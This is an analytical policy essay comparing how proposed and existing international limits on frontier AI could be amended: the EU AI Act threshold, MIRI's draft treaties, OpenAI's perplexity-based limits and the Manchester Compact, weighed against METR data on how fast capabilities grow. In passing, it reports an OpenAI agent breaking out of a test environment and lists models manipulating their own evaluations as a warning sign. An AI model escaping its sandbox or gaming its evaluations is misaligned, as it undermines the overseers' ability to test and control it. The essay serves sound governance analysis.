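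Beijing was reacting to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development but also keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China. Its foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, was friendlier, telling a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. China objected to being the target of limits it had no part in setting, which is close to Krisch's description of rules that powerful states impose on others.

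Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and that it would be enough for the U.S. and Chinese leaders to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed that the leaders discuss slowing development of the most advanced AI. It suggested starting by sharing AI research and finding a way to define urgent safety concerns. Neither step would require a country to accept limits it had not yet seen.

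## What do AI laws and treaty proposals say about changing their limits?

No treaty in force caps how capable a frontier AI model may be. The European Union has a law with a numerical threshold that officials can change, and researchers have drafted treaties built around a cap. On the same day in late November 2026, OpenAI and the British government put forward ideas for international limits. Most of the texts that include a number use it to measure the computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

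Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 operations, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposals agree more on the need to revise the threshold, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computation thresholds, argue for revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months".

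Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given capability. If the parties reset a cap once a year, then just before each reset a developer could stay under the cap and still train a model that would have needed three times as much computation as the cap allowed when the parties set it. The model would have needed only about 20% more than the cap if they reset it every two months, and 27 times the cap if they reset it every three years.

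### The European Union's threshold

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer may continue but must evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Crossing the threshold therefore has much milder consequences for a developer than breaking a ban would.

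Article 51 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Scholefield and colleagues assign this job to the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the change, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit. Either can object within three months, and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change enters into force throughout the EU when the period ends, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

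Silence counts as acceptance here, as it does at the IMO, but no country can opt out. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, which must include governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. For example, France, home to Mistral, one of the few European developers of large models, could not block a lower threshold even with Germany's support unless many other governments or the Parliament also objected.

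EU governments kept some controls that the parties to the Montreal Protocol lack. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either can also revoke the power at any time. Under the EU's founding treaties, the Commission can use such powers only to change non-essential parts of a law, and the EU's courts can annul a change that goes further. Member states also had experience with this kind of delegation in many other fields before applying it to AI.

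The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and there are arguments for both. Better algorithms mean that a new model just under 10^25 operations may match an older one above it, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as computation gets cheaper, models far from the frontier also pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. By 2025 about 30 models had passed 10^25, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Commission does not seem to have changed the threshold so far.

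The Commission can also tighten the rules without changing the threshold, by designating an individual model below it as posing systemic risk. The criteria include the model's number of users and its benchmark results. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Parliament and the Council cannot object to a designation, so this route is quicker when a single model causes concern.

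Two American measures also left revisions to officials. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and let the Secretary of Commerce revise that figure. A California bill, SB 1047, started from the same figure and would have let a state agency revise it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed the bill. Setting a limit by executive order makes it easy to update, but also easy for the next president to abolish.

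### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. It is the first AI treaty meant to bind its parties, and it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention can be amended only if every party accepts the change. Under Article 28, an amendment may be proposed by a party, the conference of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments. The conference gives its opinion on proposals from a party or the Committee, and the Committee then decides whether to approve the text. The amendment enters into force on the thirtieth day after all the parties have notified their acceptance, and they have no deadline for doing so.

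If 19 of 20 parties accepted an amendment, it would not apply even among the 19. This is stricter than the default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets the states that accept an amendment apply it among themselves. A party from outside Europe, such as the United States if it ratified, has no vote in the Committee of Ministers, so its main protection against an unwanted amendment is that it can withhold acceptance.

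The convention has no numerical limit to change, so the procedure matters less than it otherwise would. The nearest equivalent is a duty on each party to consider for itself whether certain uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium. Parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. A group of parties that wanted a cap on frontier models would do better to negotiate a separate treaty than to amend this one.

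### A draft treaty with majority voting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. With the book, they published a draft treaty online, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They write that they are neither policymakers nor versed in international law, and offer the text as an illustration.

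Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Each government would have to notify a new International Superintelligence Agency before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 in its jurisdiction, including runs by private developers. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

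An executive council of 15 countries would decide changes to the limits. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the parties would elect the other ten. The agency's head would propose a change, and the council would try to reach consensus. If it had not done so after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide, and none of the five permanent members would have a veto.

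If all 15 council members vote, eight can change the cap for every party. The council can meet with as few as ten members, and then six votes are enough. The United States and China could both be outvoted and have to stop training runs that were legal the day before. No other procedure described so far would bind a major power so quickly on something it values so much.

The agency's head could change the cap at once, without a vote, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The same power covers the size of the chip clusters the agency monitors and the kinds of research the treaty restricts.

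Under the book's draft, the same eight votes that could tighten the cap could also raise it to 10^26. Exceptions are harder to obtain than a general increase, because the council needs a two-thirds majority (10 of 15 members) to let a particular project, such as a medical one, exceed the cap. The drafters may not have intended this, and they could fix it by requiring at least as many votes to raise the cap as to grant an exception.

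The text also sets no minimum for the cap and no limit on the size of each cut. A run of 10^22 operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the council lowered the cap to 10^20, it would ban runs that take the same chips under two hours, which would stop much ordinary university research.

*Article XIV* of the same draft is meant to limit the council's power. The council may change "specific definitions and implementation methods" by majority vote, but changing the purpose of an article or the voting rules requires an amendment. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and then all of them must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

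The 90-day rule resembles the simplified procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it covers changes to the treaty's main text as well as technical ones, and a single rejection seems to be final.

The line between changing a treaty's definitions and changing its purpose is unclear. Cutting a limit from 10^24 to 10^20 changes only a number, but a government that had joined to prevent superintelligence could fairly complain that the treaty now banned ordinary AI research. The Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments is much easier to apply, because a chemical is either on the list or not.

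### A draft that gives two countries a veto

MIRI's own policy researchers revised this plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their draft keeps the ban above 10^24 operations but replaces the council of 15 with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Any other powerful states that negotiated their way onto the council would also each have a veto.

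Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the agreement can adapt fastest if as few countries as possible have to approve a change. They also argue that Washington and Beijing lead in AI by so much that no agreement would work without them. For the same reason, the two governments would probably find this draft easier to accept than the book's.

Ordinary changes to the cap start with the technical body. Article XIV lets it change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that a change stands if neither government acts. But under Article III the body's head only proposes changes, and the draft sets no deadline for a veto. Negotiators would have to settle whether a change takes effect if neither government responds, since this would decide what happens when the two are not speaking.

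The rule is clearer for emergencies. The head of the technical body may tighten a threshold at once if inaction would pose a security risk, as in the book's draft. After 30 days the change needs the council's approval, so either government can end it by refusing. The other thresholds open to emergency changes are also the same as in that draft.

The drafters present the consensus rule as a protection against pressure to relax the limits, since neither government can loosen them alone. But the rule also stops either government from tightening them alone. If training methods keep improving, a fixed limit becomes looser in practice, so a government that wanted a looser limit could get one by vetoing every cut. The draft reduces this problem by also restricting research into more efficient training. The drafters concede that some progress would continue anyway, and Article XIII lets the technical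 body test new models to see whether the thresholds need revising. These tests would serve roughly the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels.

The American and Chinese governments could each also tighten the limit without a vote. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both countries' inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse or demand changes. One government could therefore hold every other country, including its rival, to a hundredth of the official cap by refusing approval. The rival could do the same in return, which might discourage both from abusing the power or might halt all medium-sized training.

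Countries outside the council have far less say. They may suggest amendments, and the council must send them the text of any amendment it proposes, with its reasons. But an amendment takes effect once the council's members agree, without acceptance by anyone else. The United States and China could therefore rewrite the obligations of a hundred other parties. A review conference of all parties would meet every three years, but the draft gives it no power to change the text.

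Leaving is no easy remedy. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the council controls, or make them permanently inoperable. After it left, other states could still take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities, if credible evidence showed that it was trying to develop superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they should try measures such as sanctions first. Scher and colleagues think such barriers are necessary because one country that left and developed superintelligence could endanger everyone. They point to North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

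The drafters' reasoning fits their view of the danger, since a single opt-out could defeat the whole limit. But a middle-sized country would give up more control than in any treaty described earlier. It would have no vote on the cap and no right to refuse a change, and it could not keep its data centres if it left. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the agreement straight away, and suggests that the United States and China begin by exchanging information and notifying each other of large training runs.

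### Proposals with less detail on change

Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a computation threshold would have to let auditors examine their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. In their abstract they promise "a flexible structure that can adapt to ongoing research" but do not specify who would change the threshold or by what vote. The power to pause matters more than the threshold in such a treaty, because the institutes could stop a dangerous model even if the threshold were out of date.

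In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a framework convention, a form of treaty in which governments first agree on general aims and institutions and then add detailed limits in separate protocols, as they did with the ozone treaties. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal defines its limits by risk instead of computation. An international laboratory would develop any model above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop a model above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

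A limit on risk does not go out of date when algorithms improve, so the parties would have less need to amend it. The difficulty would instead lie in estimating the risk. If one expert body put a model's risk just below the unacceptable level and another put it just above, the choice of body would decide whether the developer could go ahead. Governments would probably fight over the body's membership as hard as they would over a numerical limit.

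The protocols also create a delay because, unless the convention provides otherwise, each one is a new treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. A government could therefore join the convention and stay out of every limit. The Montreal Protocol's parties avoided this delay for later cuts only by writing the adjustment procedure into the protocol.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the law website Just Security, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) focus on verification. They argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The need for verification also restricts how far parties can lower a computation cap, because inspectors can find a training run that needs thousands of chips far more easily than one that needs sixteen. If parties keep lowering the cap,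 they will at some point be unable to tell who is obeying it.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for AI developers to agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents these limits as a way to keep people in control while companies continue to build more capable AI.

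The limits OpenAI proposes would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer could pass each threshold only after showing that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. The Montreal Protocol instead started with a weak limit and tightened it.

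The proposal sets a condition for changing the limit but no procedure for doing so. Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Without a body to judge the safeguards, each company might end up judging its own, and a company under pressure from competitors would have good reason to call its safeguards adequate. OpenAI itself says that cautious developers fall behind without shared rules. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in September, and that the company stopped work on its strongest models for a while, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

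OpenAI also suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a minimum. For example, developers might agree not to train a model with a perplexity below 8, then lower the minimum to 7 once they could show they were able to monitor such models.

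OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure the week before and published the company's own scores. He suggested that developers individually adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A developer could apparently decline to adopt a limit it disagreed with, and the proposal does not bind governments. In September, however, Altman had urged the UN Security Council to support shared standards for frontier AI among countries.

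Parties might have to revise a limit less often if it were set on perplexity instead of computation. A more efficient training method lets a developer build a better model under a computation cap, but the improvement shows up in the model's perplexity. A staff member of the AI evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thought perplexity better than computation for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure for pacing.

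### Anthropic's reply

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on perplexity has three drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve scientific problems and write code. A cap on perplexity alone would not limit that second stage.

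Suppose two companies stop at the same perplexity, and one then spends ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning. Its model could be far more capable, even though both companies kept to the limit. The parties would need to be able to change the measure itself, because raising or lowering the number would not solve this.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can change the numerical threshold and add benchmarks and indicators, and both draft treaties let their technical bodies revise definitions. Governments that agreed to base a limit on perplexity would also have to agree on the test text, because every model scores better on predictable text. Whoever chose that text could loosen or tighten the limit without changing the number.

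### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact.

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
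- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement has no numerical limit and no procedure for changing the guardrails, which is understandable because principles this general would not go out of date as a computation cap does. The British government said that its AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's meeting in Miami. If those standards contained numbers, somebody would have to update them. The institute might be the obvious candidate, but other governments would then have to decide whether to accept a British agency's revisions.

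G20 leaders normally issue joint statements that every member has agreed to and that are not legally binding. They can revise a statement at the next summit without ratification, but a government that objects can block the new wording or ignore it. A compact in this form would be easy to join and easy to abandon. The G20 also includes the United States and China, neither of which has offered to accept limits that others could tighten.

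### How the procedures compare

The table covers the two legal texts, the two full draft treaties and the two political proposals. "Change" means either tightening or loosening a limit, because none of the legal texts or draft treaties has one voting rule for tightening and another for loosening.

| Text | Limit | Who can change it | Does a change bind a dissenter? | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
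| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10^25 operations | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Yes | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts it |
| Council of Europe convention | No numerical limit | The Committee of Ministers, then every party | No, any party can block it | 30 days after the last party accepts, with no deadline for accepting |
| Book's draft treaty, thresholds | Ban above 10^24 operations | A majority of a 15-member council | Yes | About a day; emergency changes apply at once but lapse after 30 days without approval |
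| Book's draft treaty, main text | Purposes and voting rules | Every party | No, any party can block it | 90 days if the council recommends it and nobody objects |
| MIRI's draft agreement, thresholds | Ban above 10^24 operations | A technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Yes, unless the dissenter is the US or China | No set period; emergency changes apply at once but lapse after 30 days without approval |
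| MIRI's draft agreement, main text | Purposes and governance | The US and China together | Yes, unless the dissenter is the US or China | As soon as both agree |
| OpenAI's proposal | Limits on capability relative to people, with no figures yet | No procedure | No, developers would volunteer | Not specified |
| Manchester Compact | Four general guardrails | No procedure | Not specified | Not specified |

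## Which procedure would suit an international limit on frontier AI?

The draft AI treaties either let a majority bind everyone or give the leading powers a veto. The procedures of the Montreal Protocol, the IMO and ICAO fall in between, but none would suit every kind of AI limit. A ceiling on what frontier AI can do would need something close to the Montreal procedure, because a single state opting out could defeat it. Rules on reporting and testing could use ICAO's looser procedure. The IMO's procedure fits AI least well, since it is the slowest of the three and still lets a state opt out.

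The choice between these procedures depends on how quickly a change takes effect, whether it covers the states that host frontier developers (chiefly the United States and China), whether one state can block or escape it, and whether states protective of their sovereignty would accept the procedure.

### How much AI changes while a procedure runs

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours for public models.

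Horizons therefore grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. A Montreal Protocol adjustment normally takes at least 12 months from the notice of a proposal, long enough for horizons to grow about 10-fold. A SOLAS amendment takes at least 24 months, long enough for about 100-fold growth. The ICAO figure below is based on three months for governments to comment on a draft and six for the standard to take effect after the Council adopts it.

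| Procedure | Shortest usual time from proposal to effect | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | About 9 months | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SOLAS amendment, shortest objection period | 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| SOLAS amendment, default objection period | 36 months | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

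The last column uses a longer doubling time because progress could slow down. As recently as January, METR (2026) put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. Even at that pace, models would improve about 11-fold during the fastest possible SOLAS amendment.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable for METR's own tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error of 10% would put a year's growth between 8-fold and 13-fold, which would not change the choice of procedure.

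It is less clear whether the trend holds for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

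The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the opposite in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with the research, and they now think AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a year would bring 100-fold growth, and an adjustment would be as slow relative to AI progress as a SOLAS amendment is now.

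Negotiators can't settle this disagreement, but they don't need to if the limit tightens when models pass a test. Tightening on fixed dates, as the Montreal schedules do, would mean assuming a pace of AI progress in advance.

### Why these figures measure pace and not risk

A model with a 10 times longer horizon is not 10 times as dangerous. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures become more complicated and take people longer to fix. Horizons also vary with the kind of task, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. A model's danger depends on what it can do in a few fields such as biology and hacking, who has access to it, how good its safeguards are and whether it acts against its users' wishes.

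Nobody knows in advance how long a model's horizon must be before it can help with a given kind of attack, but suppose the threshold is 100 hours in the relevant field. A model that starts at 27 hours could pass it in about seven months, well before a Montreal-style change could take effect. A model that starts at 1 hour and improves at the same pace would still be no help to the attacker after growing 10-fold to 10 hours, and would not reach the threshold within the year.

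Governments might find that a ceiling of 100 hours is too high when the best models are at 33 hours. Developers would then be just under six months from reaching it, and a lower ceiling proposed that day would take effect about six months after they did. For the lower ceiling to take effect in time, governments would have to propose it while models were still at about a tenth of the existing one, when the evidence of danger would probably be weak.

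Parties that lower the limit late also have to deal with models that were legal when developers trained them. New SOLAS rules on ship structure usually exempt ships already under construction when the rules take effect. Exempting existing models would leave the danger in place, so the parties would probably have to specify whether developers must withdraw them.

### Coverage, objectors and sovereignty

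The Montreal procedure is the only one of the three that would bind both the United States and China to a new ceiling even if one of them opposed it. Under the other two, either government could exempt itself by written notice, and other countries could not keep out its models as easily as its ships and aircraft.

On paper, no single state can block a change under any of the three procedures. In practice, the Montreal parties are so reluctant to vote that one delegation can delay decisions. Russia's objection to a committee nominee in November 2025 caused an eight-month delay, and AI time horizons would grow almost fivefold in that time at the current pace. The Montreal voting rule would work for an AI treaty only if the parties were willing to vote, so the treaty might need to require an automatic vote after a fixed number of days. The chemical weapons treaty comes close to this, because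 its chair has to delay a vote by only 24 hours after consensus fails.

A state that cannot opt out of a new limit may still be able to avoid it by withdrawing from the treaty before the limit takes effect. For example, if an AI treaty required 90 days' notice of withdrawal and a new ceiling took effect six months after adoption, a state could leave in time. To prevent this, the notice period would have to be longer than the time a change takes to take effect, as it normally is under the Montreal Protocol. A government worried about being trapped would want the notice period to be the shorter of the two.

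The order reverses when the procedures are ranked by how acceptable they are to states. A state protective of its sovereignty gives up least under ICAO's procedure, and under the IMO's it only has to object in time to avoid being bound. The United States and China are both bound by Montreal adjustments, but they agreed to this for products their factories could replace, and frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

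The right to opt out did not make the shipping charge acceptable to Washington, because foreign ships carrying American trade would still have had to pay it. But a state that opted out of a capability ceiling would be completely free of it. Both powers could therefore easily accept an IMO-style ceiling, and neither would gain much from the other's acceptance.

### Would weighted votes help?

A treaty could reassure the leading powers by giving them more votes, as the International Monetary Fund does. Suppose an AI treaty weights votes by share of frontier computing power, and state A holds 55%, state B 25% and all the others together 20%. A state can block a change alone if the other states' combined share is less than the share needed to pass it.

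- If a change needs 50%, A can block anything, since the others have only 45% between them. A can also pass anything alone, and B's votes never matter.
- If a change needs 80%, A and B can each block it, because the rest add up to 45% without A and 75% without B. The other states cannot block it even if they all vote together, because A and B have exactly 80%.
- If a change needs 85%, A and B can still each block it, and now they also need 5% from the others.

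B would be unlikely to join without a veto, and any threshold that gives B a veto also gives A one. Any system of weighted votes that both would accept would therefore not resolve the deadlock between them. Its main effect would be to remove everyone else's veto. That improves on consensus, under which any member of a 190-member treaty could block a decision, but it gives the other 188 little reason to join.

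The Montreal Protocol's double majority is a possible compromise. If a change needed support from a majority of members and from members holding 80% of computing power, the smaller states could block it together but not alone. They would probably use that power to bargain for money and technology, as developing countries did in the ozone talks.

Computing power is also a poor basis for votes, because a state that built data centres more slowly than others would lose votes to them. If A's share fell to 45% and B's rose to 35%, A would lose its veto under the 50% rule without having done anything wrong. It isn't clear, either, which country a chip should count towards. In November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should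 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A chip that an American company owns, keeps in a third country and rents to a Chinese company could count towards any of the three countries. Shipping's tonnage test has the same weakness, which is how a few countries with open registries came to hold so much of the vote.

### Agreeing on the steps in advance

Negotiators could avoid most votes by agreeing at the start what will happen when models reach certain levels. Shlomit Wagman, former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues for this in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman thinks negotiating a permanent speed limit for AI is unrealistic and would have governments "negotiate when to brake". They would pick early warning signs, such as AI doing more AI research by itself, models manipulating their own evaluations, or a sudden jump in the use of chips.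 When the signs showed that a danger was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified work.

This design is fast because the limit tightens as soon as the test result arrives. It also addresses much of the complaint about consent, because a parliament could see every step before it ratified the treaty, and no later meeting could add a step it had not approved. This would make approval easier in the US Senate in particular.

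Current tests are a serious obstacle to a trigger, which needs a number that rivals will both believe. Even the best measurements have wide margins of error. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a treaty had set a trigger at 8 hours, nobody could have said whether that model had passed it. Developers would have had to stop if the treaty used the top of the interval, but could have continued if it used the bottom. At the current pace, models would take about a year to get from the bottom to the top, so this drafting choice would matter as much as the whole Montreal procedure. The interval was unusually wide because METR was running out of hard tasks, and a margin of about a factor of two each way was more typical.

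Wagman's first warning sign would be just as hard to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, according to Lifland and colleagues. If the trigger were a doubling, the two governments could both cite METR and disagree about whether it had been reached.

Even so, the error may do less harm than the delay. An error of a factor of two would put a trigger about 3.6 months early or late, while an adjustment takes at least 12 months. The parties could reduce the error by using several tests and agreeing beforehand whether unclear results count as a pass or a fail. Governments that fear a catastrophe would want unclear results to trigger the limit, and governments in a hurry would want the opposite, so they would have to argue about this at the start, which is still better than doing so during an alarm.

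### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A treaty could make a ceiling harder to raise than to lower. A 15-member council might need eight votes to lower it and ten to raise it. In a treaty between two powers, either might be able to lower the ceiling alone, while raising it would require both to agree.

Under this rule, a limit would not stay too loose just because one state refused to act. But a state that is behind could use the rule against the state that is ahead. Suppose the leader's best model has a horizon of 27 hours and its rival's has one of 13.5. If the rival can freeze the ceiling at 27 hours, it will catch up in 3.6 months by continuing at its current pace. The leader would foresee this and refuse the rule. The rule is more plausible in a council with many members, where a state that is behind has to persuade others, though the leading powers are unlikely to accept such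 a council.

Making the ceiling easier to lower than to raise would make a mistaken cut hard to reverse. OpenAI's proposal depends on limits that loosen as safety methods improve, but raising the ceiling would take ten of the 15 votes, so six members could block it indefinitely. Negotiators could let each cut expire after, say, two years unless eight members voted to renew it. A cut that had lost its majority would then lapse without a vote to raise the ceiling. Expiry dates would suit a cut made on weak evidence better than one that everybody had agreed was needed.

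### Emergency limits that lapse

Both of MIRI's draft treaties let the head of the agency tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. At the current pace, AI time horizons grow by about 20% in 30 days, so an emergency change can work quickly enough, while the ordinary procedures can't. A state protective of its sovereignty might tolerate the change because it expires by default.

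The procedure could use the channel for handling AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A warning sent through the channel could start a short pause in both countries while experts worked out what had happened.

A 30-day emergency limit would have to be renewed about a dozen times before a permanent change took effect, since that takes a year under the Montreal timetable. If the United States and China could each veto renewal, either could end the limit at the next vote, and they are likely to disagree about any emergency serious enough to need a limit. The drafters could instead keep an emergency limit in force until both governments agree to lift it. That would be much safer but much harder to accept, because an international official could stop a country's most valuable research until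 its rival consented to restart it. A compromise would be to let the emergency limit run for as long as the ordinary procedure takes, without renewal, provided that the council votes on a permanent change within that time.

### Opt-outs that require an equivalent measure

The South Pacific fisheries treaty lets a member object to a decision only if it adopts an alternative with equal effect, which a panel then reviews. Under a similar rule for AI, a state that refused a lower ceiling might instead have to keep its strongest models off the internet or let inspectors check its safeguards before each training run. This would leave the state some freedom while preserving most of the protection for other states.

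Judging equivalence is mostly arithmetic for fish, but nobody has a comparable way to show that a set of safeguards makes a stronger AI model as safe as a weaker one. The panel would have to take the objecting state's word for much of its case. To prove that case, the state would have to show outsiders how its models and security work. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on agreements about advanced AI, describes this as a trade-off between security and transparency, in which the monitoring that would prove compliance risks exposing sensitive information. States with something to hide or valuable information to protect would rather not apply.

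The time a panel takes to rule on an objection does no harm if the new ceiling binds the objector until the ruling. Russia's first case took 77 days, in which AI time horizons would grow by about 60%.

### Votes on the number, ratification for the scope

The Montreal Protocol uses the most tested of these ideas. Its parties vote on the schedule for a chemical that is already controlled, but they must ratify controls on a new one. An AI treaty could likewise let the parties change the ceiling by vote and require ratification for new kinds of limit, such as a ban on a field of research.

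With AI, though, lowering the limit far enough would also extend it to other work, such as ordinary university research. Setting a minimum value for the limit, or a maximum size for each cut, would restrict this.

If a treaty sets a maximum cut, it has to be large enough to keep up with the technology. Suppose the parties may halve a computation cap once a year, while developers each year need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. Even if the parties made the maximum cut every year, the models allowed under the cap would keep getting stronger. After five years, they would be equivalent to models that had needed nearly eight times the original cap. To hold capability constant, the parties would need to be able to cut the cap by two-thirds a year. A cap on measured capability avoids this problem but depends on uncertain tests.

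### Matching the procedure to the limit

An agreement on frontier AI would probably contain several kinds of rule, and there is no reason why one procedure should serve them all.

| Type of rule | What follows if one frontier state opts out | Procedure that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of models and incidents | Others know less about that state, but the other reports are still useful | Filed differences |
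| Test methods used for information | Others can allow for the different method | Filed differences |
| Test methods that trigger a limit | The state in effect sets its own limit | One method for all, changed by vote, with no opt-out |
| Safeguards and security | It depends on what the state does instead | Opt-out only with an equivalent measure that a panel has approved first |
| Capability ceiling | The ceiling may fail for everyone | Steps agreed in advance, or binding votes within a ratified range |

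Filed differences would work for reporting because a state that files one is still reporting what it does. If China tested models for hacking skills on one set of tasks and the United States on another, each could publish its method, and others could interpret the results. ICAO's categories would carry over quite well, since a state could say whether its test was stricter than the standard, different or weaker. But aviation's audits suggest that someone would have to check that governments were filing their differences.

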